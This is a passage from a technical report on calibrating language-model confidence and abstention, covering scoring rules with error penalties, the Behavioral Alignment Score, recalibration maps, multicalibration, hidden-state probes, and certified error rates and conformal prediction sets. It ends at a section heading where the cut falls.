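Kalai and colleagues add to the old idea a proposal to print the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and to do this in the benchmarks that developers already care about. Examiners have long told human candidates how they mark errors, as in India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Publishing the threshold also makes comparisons between models fairer. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains each score best under some penalty. If it is stated, one model could in principle score best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

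Their experiment tested whether the marking affects which version of a model scores higher. They gave four models a simple safeguard, which was to write two answers and abstain if they disagreed. Under right-or-wrong marking, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When an error cost 1 point and the prompt disclosed the marking, the safeguard raised every model's score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty rather than its disclosure, because models also scored higher with the safeguard when the experimenters applied the same penalty without telling them.

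Kalai and colleagues concede several objections. Users rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test that states one is less realistic. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, though they reply that stating it still allows objective marking. The three categories of right, wrong and abstained don't reflect how serious an error is, and they leave no room for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1912".

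The experiment shows that accuracy scores would count against a safeguard, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it. But it doesn't measure how many hallucinations in current models exist because developers chose versions by accuracy score, and models may guess for other reasons.

### Scoring a confidence by the decisions it supports

A score with one threshold suits one level of risk, but people who use the same model differ in how serious an error is for them. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) average the threshold score over all users to get the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). They assume that users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each user accepts an answer if its stated confidence s is at least the user's threshold t.

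If the answer is right, every user with a threshold up to s gains 1 point, so the average gain is s. If it is wrong, each of those users loses t/(1 − t), and the average is

−∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

Under BAS, a wrong answer scores −0.19 at a stated confidence of 0.5, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. If a model has probability p of being right and reports confidence s, its expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). The slope in s, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is positive below p and negative above it, so the expected score is highest at s = p and BAS also rewards the honest report.

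The ten answers in the table near the start of this report, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, have a BAS of 0.528. Changing every confidence to 0.8 makes the ECE perfect but lowers the BAS to 0.478, because users with thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 lose five correct answers.

BAS penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it. When p = 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.130 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.047, whereas the Brier score penalizes both by 0.04.

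The Brier score can be derived from decisions in a similar way to BAS, although Wu and colleagues present this derivation as something that sets BAS apart from older scores. In the other version of the threshold score, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0. Averaged over t, this version gives a right answer 1 − (1 − s)²/2 and a wrong one 1/2 − s²/2. Apart from a constant that depends only on whether the answer was right, this is minus half the Brier loss. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites Mark Schervish's general 1989 result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores.

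The two versions favor the same decision at any single threshold, but they weight strict thresholds differently when scores are averaged across thresholds. For a user with t = 0.99, an error scores 99 points below abstaining in the version behind BAS and less than one point below it in the version behind the Brier score. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how much weight to give to people for whom errors are extremely harmful.

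Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. A model that always states a confidence of 0 gets a BAS of 0. On SimpleQA, all twelve models scored below 0, so users who trusted the stated confidences would have done better without the answers. On the AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 11.7% right with a BAS of −5.06, while GPT-oss got 75.0% right with a BAS of 0.57.

Very low scores should be interpreted with some care, though. A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence has no finite BAS, so whoever computes the score must replace the 100% with a slightly lower value. Using 0.99 gives −3.62 and using 0.999 gives −5.91, even though the model stated 100% both times.

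### How a score can affect a model

The argument so far assumes a reporter who wants the best expected score, and a language model isn't automatically such a reporter. Computing a Brier score for a thousand finished answers doesn't change the model's parameters, so tomorrow it will write the same confidences for the same questions. The score can influence what the model writes, or what users see, only if someone uses it in training, selection or the prompt.

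Training is the most direct of these, because the score becomes the reward used to adjust the model's parameters. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward that penalized wrong answers. The model learned to abstain, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%.

Selecting models by score changes which model people use without changing the models themselves. Kalai and colleagues note that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, so a scoring rule can shape later models even if no model is trained on it. New answers can't be scored until their outcomes are known, but scores on past answers can help an engineer choose the threshold or confidence measure that will filter new ones.

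Selection also weakens the incentive for honesty when the test is short, because a proper scoring rule makes honesty best for the average score but not necessarily for the chance of coming first. Suppose two models give the same answers, each with a 0.7 probability of being right, and the model with the lower Brier loss wins. One gives a confidence of 0.7 and the other always gives 1. On a single question, the exaggerating model wins whenever the answer is right, which is 70% of the time. Over ten independent questions, it must get at least nine right to win, which happens 15% of the time. Over hundreds, it almost never wins.

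### Do models follow a penalty stated in the prompt?

The easiest option is to tell the model how its answers will be scored. This requires no access to the parameters and would let one model serve users with different thresholds. The evidence is mixed on whether models respond to this information at all, and it mostly suggests that they don't respond by the right amount.

Kalai and colleagues found that models answered differently when the prompt stated how answers would be scored. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but on only 1.5% when the prompt said to always guess. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's. With a penalty of 1 for errors, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. The four models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9,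 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

In other experiments, models showed almost no response to penalties for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each error on mathematics, medicine and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but abstention hardly changed, even when the prompt told the models to base the decision on their own confidence.

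Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is how an honest model should behave, though Wang and colleagues count it as a second failure. A larger penalty for errors is a reason to abstain more often, but it doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right.

Differences in wording may explain much of the disagreement. Moon tested 12 versions of small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. The prompt stated a threshold, and in half of the conditions it also included an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

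| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75, but the models abstained just as often at t = 0.5, so the threshold in the rule had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at stricter thresholds. Anyone who tested only t = 0.75 might wrongly conclude that the added line had made the models follow the rule.

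Moon also checked individual questions. A model that compares a fixed probability with the threshold can't decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9. Without the added line, the models made this kind of reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40.1%. Moon couldn't rule out that the stated threshold changed a model's estimate of its own chances, but that would be a fault too.

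One possible explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon showed them their own answer and its supposed probability of being correct, then asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. They scored 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31 when shown their own answers and the probabilities. But when they had to judge their own chances, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about three points. None of these were frontier models, so the result may not apply to the strongest systems.

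General principles in the prompt can help somewhat. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined a request for confidence, a stated scoring rule, and five such principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1, and abstaining earned 0.4. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so the model should answer when p exceeds 0.7.

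With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions about obscure facts, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. If the model had applied the 0.7 threshold to accurate probabilities, that share would have been below 30%. Simply asking models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had less predictable effects, and Llama 3 8B then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

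Zong and colleagues forced the models to guess on the questions they had abstained from, which showed whether the withheld answers were mostly wrong. The reward for abstaining had the strongest effect, while the norms helped concentrate abstentions on likely errors. Averaged over three models, the full prompt separated right from wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative with the same answer rate. But for GPT-5 mini, ranking the answers by stated confidence and keeping the top 56% worked slightly better than the full prompt, with 32.3% of the answers kept being wrong.

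Under that alternative, the scoring layer compares the model's confidence with the threshold. Wang and colleagues tried this on *Humanity's Last Exam* with penalties of 10 or more, and it raised the average score of each of the ten models. GPT-5-nano went from −0.688 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169, on a scale where abstaining every time scores 0. But all ten stayed below zero because many wrong answers still had confidences above the threshold.

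An outside threshold guarantees that a stricter setting never accepts more answers, which the models in Moon's tests did not achieve on their own, but it doesn't guarantee that the accepted answers are worth accepting. Moon applied a threshold to P(True) after correcting the values with graded answers from the same set of questions, and at t = 0.5 it clearly beat the prompt with the "I abstain" line. When the corrections came from trivia questions and the test used obscure facts, the threshold of 0.75 accepted 29% of the answers and scored worse than accepting none.

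## What can recalibration repair?

Moon used graded answers to recalibrate P(True). Recalibration fits a map on answers already marked right or wrong, then uses it to replace each confidence with another value. If the answers a model states at 0.9 turn out to be right 60% of the time, the map can replace 0.9 with 0.6. This needs no access to the model beyond the number it writes, and it doesn't change the answers. It is the least demanding repair available, and it works very well for one kind of error.

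### Three maps

Two of the three standard maps work on log-odds. The log-odds of a confidence c are logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), which is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds z back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number T, which must be positive:

ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)

A stated confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of ln 9 = 2.20. A temperature of 2 halves this to 1.10, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.75. Temperatures above 1 pull every confidence towards 0.5, and those below 1 push every confidence away from it.

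Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope a and a shift b:

ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = −1.5, the log-odds of 2.20 become 0.5 × 2.20 − 1.5 = −0.40, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.40. The shift b can move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other, which temperature scaling can't do.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the marks, without using such a formula. Suppose the calibration set has 20 answers at each of four confidence levels.

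| Stated confidence | Right out of 20 | Share right | Isotonic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The share of correct answers is lower at a stated confidence of 0.9 than at 0.8, and a recalibration map that never decreases can't reproduce that drop. It therefore merges the two levels and maps both to 0.55, because 22 of their 40 answers are correct.

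### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

Temperature scaling always preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, and so does Platt scaling with a positive slope. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves what this implies for deferral.

A strictly increasing map g keeps answers in the same order of confidence, and ties stay ties. So for any threshold on the new scale, some threshold on the old scale accepts exactly the same answers, and vice versa. Answer rate and error rate depend only on which answers are accepted, so the possible trade-offs between them are the same on both scales. AUROC doesn't change either, because it depends only on the order of confidences within pairs of answers.

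So if a model's lowest possible error rate when answering half the questions was 15% before recalibration, it is still 15% afterward. Recalibration does make the threshold easier to choose. On a calibrated scale, answers scored 0.9 or above are right at least 90% of the time on average, so 0.9 is a sensible first threshold for someone who can tolerate 10% errors.

Isotonic regression can lose trade-offs because it creates ties. In the table above, no threshold on the new scale separates answers originally scored 0.8 from those scored 0.9. In Shen's experiments, isotonic maps reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. This is partly why Shen uses Platt scaling when certifying error rates for accepted answers.

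### Where one temperature fails

Shen tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each model gave an answer and a whole-number confidence for questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, which has grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite wrong answers based on common misconceptions. Shen fitted the maps on 200 questions from each benchmark and tested them on the remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options before running any model, because the starting version listed the correct option first in all 817 questions. A model that always picked the first letter would have scored 100% on that version.

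Some of these models state high confidence on everything and are usually wrong, and no temperature can calibrate them. Suppose every stated confidence is above 0.5 and the accuracy is below 0.5. A confidence above 0.5 has positive log-odds, and dividing a positive number by a positive T leaves it positive, so every rescaled confidence is still above 0.5. Their mean is then above 0.5 as well. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, because averaging the gaps without their signs never gives less than averaging them with their signs and dropping the sign at the end. Whatever the temperature, then,

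ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the ARC questions right, so temperature scaling can't bring its ECE below 0.245. Its ECE was 0.687 before recalibration and 0.262 with the best temperature. Platt scaling, which can shift all the confidence scores down, reduced it to 0.030. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the best temperature was 100, the limit of Shen's search range, and the ECE was within about 0.03 of the floor for temperature scaling.

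Platt scaling lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, which was already well calibrated and whose ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.033. The map was fitted on 200 answers, so it has some noise of its own.

These models discriminated poorly throughout. Gemma3-1B had an AUROC of 0.516 on ARC, so its recalibrated confidence is about one in four for nearly every answer. That figure is accurate, but a reader could have guessed it from the number of options. The largest models reached only 0.63 to 0.66. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of ARC questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.509, so even a fairly accurate model's confidence may not indicate which of its answers are wrong.

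The maps were also specific to a task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 0.9 from this model should therefore become 0.91 on ARC and 0.56 on TruthfulQA, and a layer can't apply the right correction without information about the type of question.

### Large gains on SimpleQA

Recalibration looks most effective on SimpleQA, a test on which models did terribly. Wu and colleagues fitted isotonic maps on 1,000 of its questions and tried them on 1,000 others. The BAS score averages over users with different thresholds, and always stating a confidence of 0 earns 0.

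| Model | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 |

This is a big improvement for very little work, and it doesn't take many marked answers. For GPT-oss-120B, recalibrating with 50 marked answers gave an ECE of 0.063, about as good as the 0.060 from 1,000. Using 100 happened to give a worse result, 0.093, and ten were clearly too few, at 0.239.

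Recalibration leaves the BAS values near zero. If a model with accuracy p states p for every answer, its expected BAS is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is close to p²/2 when p is small. Llama 3.3 got 19.4% right, so stating 0.194 every time would score about 0.020. Its recalibrated confidences scored 0.024, only slightly more. Confidences of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would have scored 0.194. Most of the possible improvement therefore depended on better separating right answers from wrong ones, which an order-preserving map cannot do. The recalibrated confidences are no longer misleading, but they would give few users a reason to accept an answer.

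### Outcome noise, hidden information and mapping error

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) splits the squared error of a recalibrated confidence into three parts.

Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let P be the original confidence. Let Z stand for everything a predictor could use, such as the question, the answer and the model's internal state. Write m for the probability of being right given Z, and q for the share of right answers among all those with the same P. The map replaces P by τ. The error can then be written as a sum:

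Y − τ = (Y − m) + (m − q) + (q − τ)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms. The cross terms average to zero. Among answers with the same Z, the difference Y − m averages zero while the other two differences are constant. Among answers with the same P, m − q averages zero while q − τ is constant. This leaves

E(Y − τ)² = E(Y − m)² + E(m − q)² + E(q − τ)²

The first term is outcome noise, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows Z. The second is information missing from the score, the differences in the chance of being correct among answers with the same confidence. The third is mapping error, the gap between the confidence the layer outputs and the fraction of answers that are correct. The map τ appears only in the third term, so recalibration can remove only mapping error.

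Dey and colleagues give an example in which a model states 0.9 for every answer. It gets 80% of the answers right, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The squared error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17. Mapping 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it to 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 and brings the ECE to zero. This removes the whole mapping error of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The remaining 0.16 is all hidden information, because anyone who checks the units can tell exactly which answers are wrong. If the model also has the information to tell them apart, the calibrated 0.8 is still not an honest report.

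An order-preserving map can leave a fourth loss. Suppose three equally common confidences, 0, 0.5 and 1, have true success rates of 0, 1 and 0.5. An unrestricted map could replace each confidence with its true success rate. The best non-decreasing map replaces both 0.5 and 1 with 0.75, which adds 1/24 to the mean squared error. The resulting confidences are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration check would not reveal this loss.

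### Deciding whether to adopt a repair

A recalibration map that helped on old questions may hurt on new ones, and most possible gains are small. Dey and colleagues therefore also ask when a layer should switch to the recalibrated confidence. Their rule works like a bet on a set of newly marked questions.

The layer starts with one imaginary dollar. For each marked question it computes D, the squared error of the repaired confidence minus that of the original, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It multiplies its money by 1 − sD, where the stake s is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so the money grows whenever the repair does better. If the repair is no improvement, D averages zero or more, each factor averages at most 1, and the expected final sum is at most one dollar. A layer that adopts a repair only if it ends with at least 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of adopting a useless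 one. With several candidate repairs, the required sum rises in proportion to their number.

Dey and colleagues replayed this rule on 47,400 different splits of saved results. It adopted a repair that actually lowered the error in 42.95% of them, compared with 15.09% for the empirical Bernstein bound, a standard confidence bound, at the same error limit. With 500 marked questions for the comparison, the rates rose to 79.28% and 37.82%. Neither method adopted a repair that the held-out questions showed to be useless. Of the repairs the rule adopted, 99.29% were predictors that used more inputs than the original confidence, and few were remapped scores. In a further 117,000 replays, where the remapped scores gained less than 0.001 and each comparison pool held at most 100 marked questions, the rule always kept the original confidence.

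Lowering squared error also doesn't guarantee better decisions. When the researchers refitted a map for a Qwen model on harder mathematics problems, the model's highest confidence fell from 0.900015 to 0.899516. Under a rule that accepts answers at 0.9 or above, the share of accepted answers fell from 73.0% to zero, even though the ranking had barely changed. Anyone who installs a new map should choose the threshold again.

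### Calibrating within groups

The layer has to use more than the confidence to reduce the hidden information. Multicalibration also uses the groups each question belongs to. A confidence is multicalibrated for a list of groups if it is calibrated within every group on the list. The groups may overlap, so one question can count as both medicine and law. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models.

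The usual algorithm repeats one step. It searches all combinations of a group and a confidence level for the one with the largest value of

share of all answers × (confidence − share right)²

and replaces the confidence there by the share that is right. Each step lowers the Brier score on the marked answers by exactly that value. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the algorithm has to stop once no listed group has a large gap.

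Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show that a confidence score calibrated within topics can still be badly miscalibrated for groups of answers within a topic. They calibrated such a score for the answers of Qwen3-8B. Computer-security answers with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 appeared well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options. Accuracy was 50.0% for the answers where it had and 90.6% for the rest, at nearly the same mean confidence. The sample is small, with only 53 answers in the more accurate group, but the difference is too large to be mostly due to chance.

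They therefore added groups based on the reasoning. A second language model answered yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises a claim or checks a step. The table gives Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks.

| Calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One map for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
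| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

A single map delivers between 65% and 86% of the total improvement, which is a point in favour of plain recalibration, but the groups add improvement that a single map can't. Reasoning groups did better than topic groups on three of the four benchmarks. On all four, they also improved calibration within topics compared with the single map, although the algorithm never saw the topics. The reasoning text only has to correlate with errors in a stable way, even if it isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues also keep the scores out of training, so that training doesn't reward the model for changing how its reasoning looks.

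The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. In the minutes-and-hours example, the repair works if someone listed unit conversion as a group. Language is easy to leave off the list, but *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages, across eight model families and more than 100 languages. A map fitted to a pooled, mostly English set could be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for other languages.

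Small groups get less protection even when they are listed. The definition Fedorova and colleagues use allows the average squared gap inside a group to be as large as α/μ, where α is a chosen tolerance and μ is the group's share of all answers. With α = 0.001, a group that makes up half of the answers can be off by about 4 percentage points, and one that makes up 1% can be off by about 32. Adding groups doesn't always help either. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a new group can lower the final error only if it points to errors that the existing groups leave uncorrected or would correct later, and they show that even this isn't always enough. If every possible answer were its own group, a multicalibrated confidence would be the best prediction possible, but fitting it would require marking every answer first, which would make the confidence unnecessary.

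### Reading the model's hidden states

A correctness probe gets its extra information from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer. The probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is right. Engineers train it on answers marked right or wrong, and it works only where they can read the hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

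Probes can predict correctness well within a single task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe used a single hidden state from before the model wrote any code to predict whether its first attempt would pass the tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so some of the signal, but clearly not all, comes from longer tasks being harder.

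Probes do worse on other tasks. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (2026) cites evidence that probes carry over between similar tasks but fail between different ones. Its own detector, set up with fifty general questions and answers, reached an AUROC of 0.693, which beat the model's token probabilities but would still miss many errors. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tests some reasons for such failures, including that a probe may learn surface cues, like answer length, that happen to correlate with correctness in the training set. After the training answers were balanced to remove such cues, non-linear probes trained only on TriviaQA beat conventional ones in five of six new settings, on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Long reasoning also makes probing harder. With GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, *LLMs Encode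 Their Failures* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a small neural network, so the signal was still there but in a form that the linear probe couldn't fully read.

It's also unclear how much hidden states add to information that is easier for a layer to get. Dey and colleagues compared predictors that used hidden states with predictors that used only the probabilities of all the answer options and the model's choice. Hidden states clearly lowered the Brier score in two of eight comparisons, by about 0.01. The other six were inconclusive.

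A probe can also help when there are no marked answers for a new kind of question. Dey and colleagues trained a probe on old, marked questions, ran it on new, unmarked ones, and fitted an isotonic map from the original confidence to the probe's predictions. Only the probe's average error at each confidence level affects the map, so the probe doesn't need to be right about individual answers. In the minutes-and-hours example, a probe that predicts 0.8 for everything would produce the best possible map. Across six changes of difficulty, task or subject, these maps had 4.9 to 16.4% less squared error than isotonic maps fitted on the old marks. Using the probe's predictions directly reduced the error further in all six.

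None of this is guaranteed. A probe's output is another score, with its own mapping error and hidden information. Calling it calibrated requires marked answers from the intended use.

### Why guarantees without assumptions need bins

The results so far are measurements on particular benchmarks, whereas a guarantee should hold for any model and any questions. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, worked out which recalibration maps can have such a guarantee. They assume only that marked and new answers are independent draws from the same source. They ask whether a method can guarantee, for every source and every score, that the gap between confidence and accuracy will be at most ε with probability at least 1 − α, with ε shrinking to zero as the number of marked answers grows.

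No one-to-one map, including temperature and Platt scaling, can guarantee this when scores vary continuously, as token probabilities do. Almost no score then occurs twice, and a one-to-one map keeps different scores separate. It would therefore have to give the correct accuracy for a score such as 0.81374 without any marked answers at that score.

Two imaginary worlds show why this fails. In the first, every answer is right with probability 0.5, whatever its score. In the second, answers with a given score are either always right or always wrong, and the two kinds of score are scattered at random over the scale. A finite sample with no repeated scores looks like a series of coin tosses in both worlds, so the method returns the same kind of map in both. The correct confidence for a new answer is 0.5 in the first world and either 0 or 1 in the second. A single estimate can be within ε of the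 correct confidence in both worlds only if ε is at least 0.25. Gupta and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound of 0.25 − α/2, which no amount of marked data lowers.

Platt scaling often works because real scores are much smoother than those in the second world. But that smoothness is an assumption that can't be confirmed for every value from the marked answers.

Binning avoids the problem by making fewer promises. The layer divides the scale into B intervals and gives every answer in an interval the same confidence, the share of marked answers there that are right. Each share is an ordinary average, and averages come with error bounds. With probability at least 1 − α, every interval's share is within

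√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

of the true one, where N is the number of marked answers in the interval and V is the variance of their marks. Take ten intervals, α = 0.1, and an interval where 80% are right, so that V = 0.16. With 100 marked answers in the interval, the bound is 0.31, which is nearly useless. With 1,000 it is 0.06. The 50 marked answers that were enough for a low average error on SimpleQA are nowhere near enough for a guarantee of this kind. To avoid nearly empty intervals, Gupta and colleagues use one part of the marked data to place the borders so that each interval gets about the same number of answers, and the rest to estimate the shares.

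If a model writes its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, there are at most 101 possible scores, so the layer can treat each score as a bin and replace it with the share of answers at that score that were right. Platt scaling still carries no guarantee on such scores, because its two parameters can't fit every possible pattern of accuracies. Wider bins need fewer marked answers but create more ties. A single bin gives every answer the model's overall accuracy as its confidence, as in the earlier example where a constant 0.8 was perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out errors.

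The guarantee also lapses when the new questions come from a different source. Gupta and colleagues extend it to one such change, where the mix of questions shifts but the chance of being right on a given question stays the same. The layer then gives more weight to marked answers of the kinds that have become more common. However, if the weights range from 0.5 to 2, the error bound contains a factor of (2/0.5)² = 16, and someone has to know the weights or estimate them well. Moving from trivia to obscure facts, as Moon did, is harder still, because a trivia set may contain hardly any obscure questions to give more weight to.

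## What error rates can be guaranteed, and under what conditions?

Guaranteeing an error rate for every bin requires many marked answers, but a user may only need errors to be rare among the answers the layer accepts. The layer then has to bound only one error rate, the rate above its threshold. This bound holds however good or bad the model's confidence is, as long as the marked answers come from the same source as the answers the layer will score in use.

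### Certifying a threshold

Suppose an engineer fixes a threshold in advance, and the 200 graded answers that pass it are all correct. The true error rate among passing answers could still be above zero. If it were R, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 independent answers would be (1 − R)^200, which falls to 5% at R = 0.0149. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1.5%.

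The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this to any number of errors. With k errors among n accepted answers, the bound is the rate R that solves

Σ C(n, i) R^i (1 − R)^(n−i) = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

The left side is the chance of k errors or fewer when the true rate is R, and δ is the risk that the bound fails, here 0.05. With 20 errors among 200 answers, the observed rate is 10% and the bound is about 14%. Certifying a low error rate requires many answers, even for a model that makes no mistakes. A bound of 1% requires 299 accepted answers without an error, and a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995.

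Engineers usually try many thresholds, rather than fixing one in advance, and keep the one that lets the most answers through. This favours thresholds that happened to look good on the marked answers. The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried, so that the chance that even one bound fails stays below 5%. The correction allows far fewer errors. For a 10% error budget, 200 accepted answers may include 12 errors if only one threshold was tried, but only 8 if twenty were.

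Shen used this procedure on the small models and two benchmarks described earlier. Because Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers, the 200 marked questions used to fit each map could also be used to certify the threshold. With a 20% error budget, the procedure certified a threshold for three of the 22 pairs of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Answer rate | Error rate on test questions |
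|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No pair received a certificate at the 10% budget. Sample size explains much of this. The best model got 8.2% of the ARC test questions wrong, so it would be expected to make about 16 errors in 200 answers, twice as many as the corrected bound allows with twenty thresholds. At that error rate, a certificate for 10% would require roughly 2,000 marked answers. The procedure also did not certify Gemma3-12B on ARC at the 20% budget, although that model got only 10.8% of the test questions wrong. A missing certificate can therefore mean that there were too few marked answers, and is weak evidence about the model by itself.

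The certificate also applies only to the benchmark used to choose the threshold. Shen took thresholds chosen for a 20% error budget on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA with five models. All five exceeded the budget, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. About half of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that passed the threshold were wrong.

### Sets that contain the right answer

With conformal prediction, the layer instead returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a probability chosen in advance, called the coverage. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a multiple-choice test with 200 calibration questions and an error target of 10%.

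1. For each calibration question, compute a score that is high when the model gives the right option a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability.
2. Sort the 200 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply 200 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 180.9, and round up. The 181st smallest score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every option with a score at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9, the layer returns every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.1. For example, when four options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it returns the first three.

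The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means that the new question could swap places with any calibration question without changing the joint distribution. The score of its right option is therefore equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. The set contains the right option if that score lands in one of the first 181 places, which happens with probability 181/201, or 90.05%. If no scores tie, the coverage also can't exceed the target by more than 1/201.

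This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. If the model scored options at random, coverage would still be 90%, but the sets would contain 3.6 of the four options on average. Better confidence scores make the sets smaller without changing the guaranteed coverage, so coverage is not evidence that a model's confidence is honest or even informative.

Free text has no list of options to go through. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024) sample answers from the model and add them to a set until a calibrated stopping rule indicates that the set contains at least one acceptable answer. A second calibrated rule rejects low-quality samples. The user must still work out which answers in the set are acceptable.

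### Deleting doubtful claims

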